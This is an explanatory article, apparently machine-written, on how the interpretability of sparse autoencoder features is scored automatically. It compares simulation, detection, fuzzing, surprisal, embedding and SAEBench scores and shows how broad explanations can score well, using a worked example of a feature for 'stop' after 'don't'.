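# Scoring the interpretability of sparse autoencoder features: the methods and how far their results agree

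## What is scored: features, explanations and the parts of a scoring pipeline

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few features from a set that can contain millions. Many of the features appear to respond to something a person could name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, legal terms or errors in computer code. Since 2023 researchers have checked such names automatically. A language model describes what a feature responds to, and a language model then tests the description on new text and returns a score. Researchers now use several kinds of score to judge single features and to compare whole autoencoders, as van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, so it matters whether the scores agree.

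### From neurons to features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it turns every token into a long list of numbers, some of which are the outputs of individual neurons. Trying to understand the model by working out what each neuron responds to tends to fail, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

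One suspected cause is superposition. A layer of 512 neurons has only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly at right angles. If the model gives each concept its own direction, and only a few concepts occur in any one place, it can store more concepts than it has neurons, with a little interference between them. Each neuron then helps represent many concepts. On this view, the concepts can still be read, but along directions that each combine many neurons.

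A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to find those directions. Write x for the list of numbers that the model holds at one token. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant and sets every negative result to zero. The output is one number per feature, its activation. The decoder gives each feature a fixed direction d and adds the directions up, each weighted by its activation:

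f(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, b and c are learned constants, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training lowers the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations at each token, to fix the number of active features in advance. The paper reports an autoencoder with 16 million features trained on GPT-4. The largest autoencoder in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) has 34 million features for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 active on an average token.

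Nothing in this training refers to concepts. The hope that features will be easier to understand than neurons rests on the idea of superposition and has to be checked. In one of the first checks, a member of Bricken and colleagues' team rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. The rubric covered how confident the rater was in an explanation and how well the activations fitted it. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not even form a guess, while the median feature scored 12, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The features also do not simply duplicate individual neurons. For 82% of the features that Templeton and colleagues sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

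The blind rating covered 162 features and neurons because the work was slow. At one minute per feature, one person working full time would need about eight years to rate a million features, and a minute is hardly enough to read the texts on which a feature is active.

### The explain-then-score pipeline

Automated scoring was used on neurons before it was used on sparse autoencoder features. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) used GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. The vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. Later that year, Bricken and colleagues applied the same procedure to features, as did Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues separately in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*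 (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that illustrates the steps well.

The pipeline begins by running the model and its autoencoder over a large body of text to record where each feature is active. Some features drop out at this stage. In an autoencoder with 131,000 features per layer, trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B, about 15% of the features never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, and about 30% activated 200 times or fewer.

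The next step is to select texts for each feature. Paulo and colleagues take 40 snippets of 32 tokens, mark the tokens on which the feature is active and list the strength of each activation. The snippets may be those with the strongest activations, or they may come from the whole range of activation strengths.

A language model, called the explainer, then reads the snippets and writes a short explanation. For one feature, the snippets included "will return to about its" and "want to quickly circle back", and the explainer described the feature as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often indicating a return.

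Finally, a language model acting as scorer receives the explanation and held-out texts, which the explainer has not seen, but not the true activations. In simulation scoring, it predicts an activation for every token. In detection, it identifies which texts fit the explanation, and in fuzzing, which texts have the right tokens marked. The score measures how well its answers match the feature's real behaviour. Cunningham and colleagues report simulation scores for the first five features in one of their autoencoders. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" −0.11, which is worse than no explanation.

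The explainer and scorer can be the same model or different ones. Either way, the procedure is cheap enough to run on every feature. In July 2024, EleutherAI put the cost of explaining and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods.

The explanation is written as a summary of some texts, but in the last step the scorer uses it as a concept query, a description to check other texts against. Paulo and colleagues compare this to a search engine, where the explanation is the query and the activating texts are the documents it should retrieve.

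Researchers can also start with a concept and look for a feature that matches it. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five features most active on its final token, and had a person judge whether the explanation of any of them singled out the concept. Gao and colleagues collected 61 sets of labelled texts and looked for the feature that best predicted each label. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between tasks where the concept is an output and tasks where it is an input, and argue that sparse autoencoders are much better suited to tasks where it is an output. A feature may therefore have a good explanation even if the concept a researcher had in mind has no feature of its own.

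### Too broad and too narrow: the "stop" feature

A feature might be active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". This example comes from a neuron in the OpenAI project. According to the contributions list of Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), Leo Gao found the neuron and was the first on the project to notice that explanations tended to be too broad. EleutherAI later recast the neuron as a feature whose explanation can be wrong in two ways.

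Recall and precision describe the errors. Recall is the share of activating texts that the explanation picks out. Precision is the share of the texts it picks out that are activating. Suppose a large collection contains 1,000 texts with the word "stop", and the word follows "don't" in 40 of them and "won't" in 10. The feature is active only on those 50 texts.

| Explanation | Texts picked out | Recall | Precision |
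|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" (too broad) | 1,000 | 100% | 5% |
| "stop" after "don't" (too narrow) | 40 | 80% | 100% |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 50 | 100% | 100% |

The broad explanation is wrong about 950 texts and the narrow one misses only 10, yet a scoring test can easily rank the broad one higher. If the test combines the 50 activating texts with 50 drawn at random from the whole collection, hardly any of the random texts will contain "stop". A scorer using the broad explanation then gets nearly everything right, while one using the narrow explanation still misses 10 texts. EleutherAI therefore calls randomly sampled counterexamples a weak signal for precision. Gao and colleagues expect the problem to worsen as autoencoders get larger, because their features become rarer and more specific.

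The terms used for these measures are easy to confuse. Templeton and colleagues use "specificity" for how reliably the concept is present when the feature is active, and "sensitivity" for how reliably the feature is active when the concept is present. If the explanation is treated as the classifier and the feature as the truth, their specificity corresponds to the explanation's recall and their sensitivity to its precision. The broad "stop" explanation would therefore get a perfect score for specificity in their sense. Templeton and colleagues measured specificity on about 1,000 activations for each of four features, but had more difficulty measuring sensitivity, partly because it is hard to produce texts about a concept without bias.

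### The statistics

Most scores are one of four standard statistics. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so only the order of the numbers counts. If a feature's true activations on four tokens are 0, 1, 2 and 10 and the scorer predicts 0, 1, 2 and 3, the Spearman correlation is 1 and the Pearson correlation is about 0.88. Researchers use correlation both to score a single feature, by comparing its true and predicted activations, and to measure how far two kinds of score agree across many features.

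AUC applies when the scorer gives each item a graded answer, such as its confidence that a text fits the explanation. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher value than a randomly chosen negative one, so it doesn't depend on the threshold for a yes. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

Balanced accuracy, used for plain yes-or-no answers, is the mean of the accuracy on positive items and the accuracy on negative items. EleutherAI's detection test has 50 activating and 20 non-activating texts per feature, so a scorer that always answered yes would be right 71% of the time. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as expected from random guessing.

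Guessing gives 0 for a correlation and 0.5 for the other two, so the same score can mean different things. A simulation score of 0.6 is fairly strong, but a detection score of 0.6 is not far above chance.

### Explanation, feature or autoencoder

A score is produced by a pipeline with several parts, and people use it to judge different parts. Paulo and colleagues name three uses: measuring how faithful an explanation is to the feature, flagging features that have no simple explanation, and, by averaging scores, detecting an autoencoder that is poor overall.

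Only the quality of the explanation is close to what the procedure tests, and even there the scorer has a share in the result, because a weaker scorer gives lower marks to the same explanation. The step from the explanation to the interpretability of the feature is larger. A feature can be perfectly clear and still score badly because the explainer missed the point. Paulo and colleagues give two cases in which they changed nothing but the choice of texts for the explainer:

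- From its strongest texts, one feature received an explanation about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. From texts across the whole range it received one that also took in "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. Accuracy in detection rose from 0.74 to 0.93.
- Another feature went the opposite way. Texts from the whole range led to a vague explanation about words near prepositions and articles, with an accuracy of 0.54. The strongest texts led to one about food and leftovers, with 0.89.

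Anyone who saw only the 0.54 would have judged the second feature meaningless, so a low score is weak evidence against a feature unless somebody has tried other explanations. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, go further and object to requiring an explanation at all. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can grasp it well enough to tell activating from non-activating texts, even if no short phrase captures it, and they propose tests that don't use one. High scores can mislead too, since the broad "stop" explanation scores high but misstates the meaning of a feature that is interpretable.

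Judging a whole autoencoder by its average score creates further problems. The average covers only the features that could be scored, and 65% of the features in Templeton and colleagues' 34-million-feature autoencoder were dead, meaning inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens. It also leaves out concepts that have no feature. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. The average doesn't measure how much of the model's activity the features capture. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activity at one layer with the reconstruction from their 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. Features that are active very often can also inflate the average. Gao and colleagues found them trivial to explain, at least with their own test based on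 token patterns.

An average score might still rank autoencoders if the rest of the pipeline stayed fixed, but the pipeline usually changes between papers. Van der Ben and colleagues compared three autoencoders on each of two language models. For all four scores they tried, the choice of texts, explainer and wording together accounted for more of the variation than the choice of autoencoder did.

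## Simulation scoring: predicting the activation of every token

A reader given only a correct explanation of a feature should be able to predict the feature's activation on new text. In simulation scoring, a language model makes these predictions. William Saunders developed the first version for OpenAI's project on GPT-2's neurons.

### From an explanation to a correlation

OpenAI ran GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 50,000 texts and recorded each neuron's activations. GPT-4 then wrote an explanation of each neuron, using texts from the 20 that activated it most. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in their class notes on this work, *Automated Interpretability*, report that strongly activating texts led to better explanations than random ones. GPT-4 was also the scorer, predicting an activation between 0 and 10 for every token.

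The score is the Pearson correlation between true and predicted activations. Write aᵢ for the true activation on token i, sᵢ for the predicted one, and ā and s̄ for their means:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

The sums run over the tokens of all the scoring texts. A scorer can therefore score higher by identifying which texts contain strong activations, as well as by finding the right tokens within a text. Some control experiments separate these two abilities.

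The predictions need not be on the feature's own scale. Multiplying every prediction by a positive number c and adding a constant k changes the mean in the same way, so each difference sᵢ − s̄ becomes c(sᵢ − s̄). The c then cancels because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator. This helps because an explanation such as "legal terms" doesn't specify whether the feature peaks at 3 or at 300. It also makes the score lenient, because a scorer that gives every legal term a 10 and every other token a 5 does just as well as one that gives 10 and 0.

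A high correlation doesn't show that the explanation captures what the neuron does in the model, so OpenAI also tried ablation scoring. OpenAI replaced the neuron's activations with the predicted ones while GPT-2 was running, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. The score is 1 if they don't change, and 0 if they change as much as they would with the neuron fixed at its average activation. Atkinson and Feucht call this method the gold standard, but it takes a lot of compute, and OpenAI mostly used the correlation as a reasonable substitute.

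OpenAI found explanations that scored at least 0.8 for over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, but considered most of these neurons not very interesting.

### Reading out the predictions

In the token-by-token method, the scorer receives a separate prompt for each token. The prompt contains the explanation and the text up to that point, and the scorer outputs a single number, the predicted activation. A sample of 640 tokens takes 640 prompts.

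OpenAI's all-at-once method needs only one prompt per text. The prompt lists the tokens one per line, each followed by the word "unknown" in place of its activation. The scorer doesn't have to generate any text, because a language model computes, at every position in the prompt, a probability for each token that could come next. Just before each "unknown", these include probabilities for the numbers 0 to 10. Researchers discard the probabilities of all other tokens, rescale the rest to add up to 1, and average the numbers, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if the scorer gives 0 a probability of 0.6, 5 a probability of 0.2 and 10 a probability of 0.1, with the remaining 0.1 on other tokens, the predicted activation is (0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 10) / 0.9, or about 2.2.

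The trick requires the probabilities of tokens in the prompt, which Paulo and colleagues note that the providers of leading closed models do not release. Researchers must therefore run a model on their own machines or use the token-by-token method at five to seven times the cost. In an early study, Cunningham and colleagues used GPT-4 to write explanations but the weaker GPT-3.5 to simulate, because OpenAI's public interface returned probabilities only for GPT-3.5. The choice of scorer can affect the results. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher simulation scores on average than Llama 3.1 70B.

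The scorer can also write out all its predictions in a single answer, as Claude 2 did for Bricken and colleagues. The written numbers leave out the probabilities the scorer assigns to other values. If it assigns a 30% probability to an activation of 10 and 70% to 0, averaging by probability gives a prediction of 3, but the scorer will most likely write 0. If it writes 0 for every token, the correlation is undefined, because the formula divides by zero when the predictions don't vary. Bricken and colleagues gave such features a score of 0.

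### The same explanation on two samples

Take the feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", and give the scorer the broad explanation "stop". The scoring text has ten tokens:

| Token | Don't | stop | now | , | the | bus | stop | is | close | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

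The mean activation is 0.1 and the mean prediction is 0.2. The numerator is 0.8 and the two sums in the denominator are 0.9 and 1.6, so the score is 0.8 / √(0.9 × 1.6), or 0.67. With the same feature, explanation and scorer, replacing "bus stop" with "bus ride" raises the score to 1.0, because the scorer then marks only the first "stop" and its predictions match the activations exactly.

More generally, when activations and predictions are all 0 or 1 and both are rare, an explanation that covers every token on which the feature is active, plus some others, has a correlation close to the square root of its precision. An explanation that covers only some of the active tokens and no others has a correlation close to the square root of its recall. In the collection described earlier, 50 of the 1,000 uses of "stop" activate the feature, so the broad explanation would score about √0.05, or 0.22.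 The narrow one, "stop" after "don't", would score about √0.8, or 0.89. On a sample without any of the other 950 uses, the ranking reverses, because the broad explanation rises to 1.0 while the narrow one stays near 0.89.

### From neurons to features

According to Atkinson and Feucht, OpenAI had two reasons for not scoring on random texts alone. Neurons are rarely active, so a small random sample contains too few activations to be representative. Many neurons are also polysemantic, so there may be no simple explanation of everything they do. OpenAI therefore also reported scores from top-and-random sampling, which mixes the texts with the strongest activations and random ones. These scores were higher.

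In the same project, OpenAI also looked for directions in the model's activity that could be explained better than single neurons. It started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it and simulate its activations, adjusted the direction so that its real activations correlated better with the simulated ones, and repeated the process. In one layer, the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons. But the procedure optimised the same score used to evaluate it, so the result shows that directions with good explanations exist without showing that the model uses them.

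A sparse autoencoder finds its directions without reference to the score, which makes a high score more informative. The two teams that adapted simulation to such features in 2023 used quite different samples:

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer sees | 5 fragments of 64 tokens | 49 snippets |
| Scorer sees | 5 top fragments and 5 random ones | 6 top snippets, 24 from the rest of the activation range, 10 random, 20 with the top tokens in other contexts |
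| Predictions per feature | 640 | 540 |
| Scorer | GPT-3.5 | Claude 2 |

Cunningham and colleagues took one fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text and rescaled the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. They agreed that random fragments would be the better test if the sample were large enough. But a random sample of only 640 tokens would probably include strong activations of only the most common features, so they mixed in the top fragments.

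Their random fragments were also only partly random, because the feature's activation had to vary within each one. The feature was therefore active somewhere in all ten fragments, and the scorer never had to recognise a text where it was inactive throughout. For the "stop" feature, a mention of a bus stop would have counted against the broad explanation only if "don't stop" or "won't stop" occurred within the same 64 tokens. The protocol also skipped any feature with fewer than 20 suitable fragments, so the rarest features received no score.

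As a check, the team rescored its features without the top fragments. The scores fell considerably, as they had for OpenAI's neurons. The features still scored higher than individual neurons, random directions and the directions from two standard statistical methods, especially in the early layers. Their advantage therefore did not come from top-and-random sampling, although that sampling had raised their scores.

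Bricken and colleagues argued that, for a sparse feature, top-and-random sampling mainly tests whether the scorer can tell large activations from zero. They wanted to test the whole range of activations, so they drew half of their 60 snippets, each nine tokens long, from across that range. They used Spearman correlation, though Pearson gave almost identical results. Features scored significantly higher than neurons by this measure too.

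The 20 snippets with the top tokens in other contexts address the "stop" problem. For a feature active on "the" in texts about machine learning, these snippets contain "the" in texts about other subjects. An explanation that mentions only the word will lead to false predictions of activation in all of them, which lowers its score. Bricken and colleagues thus included counterexamples that a random sample would almost never contain.

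A sample built this way is very unlike ordinary text, where a typical feature is active on between one token in 1,000 and one in a million. Bricken and colleagues tried to correct for this with importance weights, which counted tokens from random snippets fully and tokens from each part of the activation range in proportion to how often such activations occur. Almost all the weight then fell on random snippets, where the features are hardly ever active, and many features scored close to zero. They concluded that the weights favoured overly restrictive explanations and penalised even a small rate of false alarms. For example, if a feature is active on one token in 100,000, a scorer that finds every true activation but wrongly marks one token in 1,000 has a precision of about 1% and, by the square-root rule, a score of about 0.1.

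### Simulation in 2025 and 2026

Simulation is still used, but usually as one of several scores. In 2025, Paulo and colleagues computed it for 800 explanations to compare it with their cheaper scores. In 2026, van der Ben and colleagues included it among four scores, with Google's Gemini Flash making the predictions. The average simulation score for one autoencoder was between 0.57 and 0.71 on four collections of text, but the scores of individual features changed almost completely from one random draw of texts to the next.

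*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) applies simulation scoring to vision models, using SigLIP, a model that matches images to descriptions, as the scorer. Earlier explanations of neurons in these models scored poorly.

The names of the scores vary more than the method does. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines its "auto-interpretability score" as the accuracy with which a language model predicts whether a text activates the feature. Cunningham and colleagues had used nearly the same name for a token-level correlation. Features from the standard autoencoders in Cui and colleagues' paper scored between 72% and 80%, but these accuracies are not comparable to correlations of 0.72 to 0.80.

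### Broad explanations and the number of random texts

The main objection to simulation is that it lets overly broad explanations score well. Huang, Geiger and colleagues, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), tested OpenAI's explanations against a stricter standard, reading each one as a claim that the neuron is active on all texts that refer to a concept and on no others. Even the explanations to which OpenAI's method assigned the highest confidence had high error rates. Atkinson and Feucht add that many of the best-scoring explanations are extremely vague. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* reports that many other common scores do not change even after massive changes to the concept labels, so they may share this weakness.

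The fault arguably lies with the sample, since the formula does penalise false alarms, as the ten-token example shows. Enough random texts will include some counterexamples, and the number needed depends on how common they are. If one fragment in 1,000 contains "stop" in a sense that doesn't activate the feature, five random fragments have about a 0.5% chance of including one, and it takes nearly 700 for an even chance.

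One counterexample isn't enough, either. If the feature is active once in each of five top fragments and the broad explanation marks one token too many, its precision is 5/6 and its score is about 0.91, still slightly above the narrow explanation's 0.89. A second counterexample lowers the score to about 0.85. Finding two would take 2,000 random fragments on average, or 128,000 predictions for a single feature, where Cunningham and colleagues made 640. So the reply is correct in principle, but hardly anyone could make that many predictions for every feature in an autoencoder. A sample that large would also bring back the problem Bricken and colleagues had with importance weights, because every token the scorer marked by mistake would count heavily against the explanation.

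Choosing counterexamples deliberately, as Bricken and colleagues did, requires far fewer resources, but the score then depends on how well the chosen texts represent the ways an explanation can be too broad. Texts that use a word in the wrong context are easy to find by searching for that word, but an explanation that is too broad in topic or tone needs other kinds of counterexamples.

Paulo and colleagues object to having the scorer predict numerical activations. Most features are active in less than 0.1% of the data, so most of the variation in a feature's activation comes from whether it is active at all rather than how strongly. A scorer that predicted only whether the feature is active would lose little of this information and could judge many more texts for the same money.

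## Asking a language model which texts match the explanation

Paulo and colleagues treat an explanation as a binary classifier. A scorer that has read a good explanation should be able to tell texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. They built four scores on this idea (detection, fuzzing, surprisal and embedding) and a fifth, intervention scoring, for the effects of changing a feature.

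### How much a yes or no leaves out

Paulo and colleagues infer from the sparsity of the features that a very simple predictor captures most of the variance in a feature's activation. This predictor gives the feature's mean non-zero activation wherever the feature is active and zero everywhere else. If they are right, asking the language model for only a yes or no loses little information.

Splitting the variance into two parts shows when this is true. Let p be the share of tokens on which the feature is active, and μ and σ the mean and standard deviation of its non-zero activations:

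variance = p(1 − p)μ² + pσ²

The μ² term comes from the difference between off and on, and the σ² term from variation in strength while the feature is on. Both shrink in proportion to p as the feature gets rarer, so rarity alone doesn't make the on-off term dominate. For any rare feature, the on-off term's share of the variance is close to μ² / (μ² + σ²). That share is 75% if the non-zero activations are spread evenly between zero and a maximum. It falls to 50% if they follow an exponential distribution, with many weak activations and a few very strong ones, because σ then equals μ.

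The argument therefore also requires the non-zero activations to be fairly similar in strength. For some features they probably aren't, and the differences matter to what the feature means. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is strongly active on mentions of the bridge, but Templeton and colleagues also found weak activations on other San Francisco landmarks, which a yes-or-no test treats the same as the strong ones.

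### Detection

In detection, the scorer receives the explanation and five short texts in random order, with no tokens marked. It replies with a list of five digits: 1 for each text that it expects to activate the feature, and 0 for each of the others. For the feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", one batch might look like this:

| Text | Feature active? | Answer given "stop" | Answer given "stop" after "don't" |
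|---|---|---|---|
| please don't stop on my account | yes | 1 | 1 |
| the rain won't stop before Friday | yes | 1 | 0 |
| get off at the next bus stop | no | 1 | 0 |
| a glass of cold milk with | no | 0 | 0 |
| elected to the council in 1987 | no | 0 | 0 |

With either explanation, the model classifies four of the five texts correctly. With the broad one, it gets both activating texts and two of the other three right, for a balanced accuracy of 0.83. With the narrow one, it gets one activating text and all three others right, for a balanced accuracy of 0.75.

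A full test consists of many such batches. EleutherAI ranked a feature's activating texts by activation strength, divided them into ten equal groups and drew five from each. Paulo and colleagues later drew ten from each group and added 100 non-activating texts, so there were equal numbers of both kinds and accuracy was the same as balanced accuracy. Explanations written from a feature's strongest texts fit its weaker activations less well, which a test on the strongest texts alone would not reveal.

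Detection is more forgiving than simulation because the scorer doesn't have to find the token on which the feature is active. Its results also depend on how generously the scorer reads an explanation. The prompt in Paulo and colleagues' paper includes a worked example about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position". The sample answer marks a text about tackles and guards as a match but not one about a defensive end, so the scorer has no clear standard for near misses.

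### Fuzzing

Fuzzing applies the same kind of test to individual tokens. The scorer again gets the explanation and five texts, but some tokens in each text are marked. For each text, it answers 1 if every marked token fits the explanation and 0 otherwise. The name comes from software testing, where engineers feed a program faulty inputs to find its weak points.

| Marked text | Marking correct? | Answer given "stop" | Answer given "stop" after "don't" |
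|---|---|---|---|
| please don't «stop» on my account | yes | 1 | 1 |
| the rain won't «stop» before Friday | yes | 1 | 0 |
| please don't stop on «my» account | no | 0 | 0 |
| the rain won't stop «before» Friday | no | 0 | 0 |

EleutherAI used 70 activating texts per feature, marking 50 correctly and 20 incorrectly. For each incorrect item, it marked randomly chosen tokens where the feature was inactive, matching the average number of marked tokens per text. As in detection, the score is the share of right answers.

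The two tests expose different faults in an explanation. For the feature that is active on "the" in texts about machine learning, an explanation that mentions only the topic would do well in detection, but in fuzzing it would give the scorer no way to tell which marks are correct. One that mentions only the word "the" would do well in fuzzing but poorly in detection, because "the" occurs in most texts. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both tests.

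When EleutherAI inspected individual features, the scorer failed badly on the incorrectly marked texts in fuzzing, even though the task should be easy because a random wrong token is seldom a plausible one. The team suspected that the task was too hard for the model and found this worrying. Another problem is that the way the items are built may give away answers without the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) shows this for fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features.

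### Why more random texts don't help

Fuzzing does little to expose a broad explanation, since "stop" fails only if an incorrect mark happens to fall on another "stop" in the same text. For detection, a formula shows how common counterexamples would have to be. Let R be the recall, and f the share of non-activating texts that the scorer wrongly picks out:

balanced accuracy = (R + 1 − f) / 2

If 80% of the activating texts contain "don't stop" and the rest "won't stop", the narrow explanation has R = 0.8 and f = 0, for a score of 0.9. The broad one has R = 1, so it scores higher as long as f is below 0.2, meaning that fewer than a fifth of the non-activating texts contain "stop" in some other context. If one in 1,000 random texts does, the broad explanation scores 0.9995 on average.

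Adding random texts doesn't change this average, because f is a share and stays at one in 1,000. It would change the correlation in simulation. Detection takes less compute per text, but with balanced accuracy, testing more texts only gives a more precise estimate of the same lenient score.

Finding better counterexamples would take a deliberate search. EleutherAI tried texts that activate a feature's neighbours, which are features with similar decoder directions. A neighbour of the "stop" feature might be active on other uses of the word. The method didn't fully account for neighbours that are active on the same texts as the feature, so the team put the results in an appendix. Paulo and colleagues return to the idea and cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of explanations did not distinguish a feature from its close neighbours. For fuzzing, EleutherAI suggested replacing an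 activating token with a synonym that doesn't activate the feature, to check whether an explanation is precise enough about the word.

### Surprisal: does the explanation make the text easier to predict?

In surprisal scoring, researchers give a language model an explanation followed by a text and measure the probability it assigns to the text, rather than asking it a question. A relevant explanation should raise the probability of texts that activate the feature.

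Write z for the explanation, z₀ for a fixed stand-in ("Various unrelated sentences") and p(x | z) for the probability that the model assigns to text x after reading z. The value of the explanation for that text is

V(x) = log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

Some texts are hard to predict whatever comes before them, which lowers both terms, so subtracting one from the other reduces this effect. The score is the AUC from using V to distinguish activating from non-activating texts.

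The log probability of a text is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. Suppose the correct explanation of the "stop" feature raises the probability of "stop" after "won't" from 0.05 to 0.5 and leaves the other tokens unchanged. V is then log 10, or about 2.3 with natural logarithms. On a text about milk, V would be close to zero. But the broad explanation could also make "stop" more probable after "bus", so surprisal scoring also needs counterexamples to show that the explanation is too broad.

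Paulo and colleagues used the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, which has no training in following instructions. The prompt begins with several descriptions, each followed by matching sentences, so that the model predicts sentences that fit the description it is given. The team thinks the set-up could be improved, since surprisal agreed least with the other scores. One likely weakness is that V adds up changes over the whole text. When a feature depends on a single word, small changes in the probabilities of about 30 other tokens can outweigh the change in that word's probability.

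### Embedding: the explanation as a search query

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector, in such a way that texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Embedding scoring takes the comparison with a search engine literally: the query consists of the explanation and an instruction to retrieve sentences that could be related to it. For a query vector q and a text vector e, the match is the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

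cos(q, e) = q · e / (‖q‖ ‖e‖)

The cosine similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The score is again an AUC, with this similarity as the graded answer.

Paulo and colleagues used an embedding model with 400 million parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters didn't give significantly better scores, though they consider the question underexplored. The small model makes embedding the fastest of the four methods, and researchers can reuse a text's vector for every explanation they test on it.

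Embedding scoring is limited because one vector has to represent the whole text. A query about food will find texts about food, but "please don't stop on my account" and "the rain won't stop before Friday" have little in common except the pattern that the explanation describes. In the team's main tests on Gemma 2 9B, the median score was 0.68 for embedding, 0.74 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing. The gap could reflect this limitation, but the embedding score is an AUC and the other two are accuracies, so they are not directly comparable.

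### A rubric instead of a yes or no

Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well an explanation fits a text on which the feature is active, with the active part highlighted:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The feature is irrelevant to the text |
| 1 | It is only vaguely related, or related to a part away from the highlight |
| 2 | It is loosely related to the highlighted part, or related to text near it |
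| 3 | It cleanly identifies the highlighted part |

The scale combines what detection and fuzzing test separately, since an explanation with the right topic but the wrong tokens gets a middling rating. But the model rates only activating texts, so the ratings measure specificity. The broad "stop" explanation would presumably get a 3 every time.

The team plotted the ratings against activation strength for four features chosen for their straightforward meanings. The strongest activations fitted the explanations very well, and the fit got worse as activations weakened. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that, by this rubric, the median text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature is irrelevant to the bridge. It argues that naming a feature after its strongest activations describes its extreme cases rather than its typical ones.

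Templeton and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most and that very weak ones are probably not very meaningful. This is a reasonable defence of the feature's name if the aim is to predict how the feature affects the model's output. It is weaker if the aim is to use the feature as a detector, because most detections would be weak activations. An average rating also depends on how much weak activations count, since a sample of all activations contains many more of them than a sample spread evenly over strengths. The team also rated randomly chosen features and neurons, and found the features significantly more specific.

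### The SAEBench score

Researchers who compare whole autoencoders often use a standard package, *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025). The paper combines eight measures and applies them to more than 200 autoencoders. One of the eight, the automated interpretability score, is a small version of detection that covers 1,000 features per autoencoder, with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, spell out the steps:

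1. The explainer reads 15 windows of 21 tokens each, with active tokens marked. Ten come from the feature's strongest activations and five from a random draw that favours stronger ones.
2. The judge reads the explanation and 14 other windows without marks: two of the strongest, two from the weighted draw and ten chosen at random.
3. It lists the windows that it expects to activate the feature, or answers "None".
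4. A window counts as activating if any token in it exceeds 1% of the feature's highest recorded activation. The score is the share of the 14 windows that the judge gets right.

Each of the 14 windows is worth about seven percentage points, so a single feature's score is coarse, and only the average over many features is very useful. The mix of windows also makes the scale narrow. If none of the random windows activates the feature, a judge that always answers "None" gets ten of the 14 right, or 71%. The broad "stop" explanation would usually score 100%, while the narrow one would miss a fifth of the four activating windows on average and score 94%.

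Karvonen and colleagues found that the score generally rises as autoencoders grow from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, and Paulo and colleagues also report higher scores for larger autoencoders. Larger autoencoders may well have clearer features, but part of the rise could come from the test. Their features tend to be rarer, and a random window is less likely to contain a near miss for a rarer feature. Karvonen and colleagues note that researchers have struggled to find statistically significant differences between autoencoder designs with this kind of evaluation.

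### One name, several numbers

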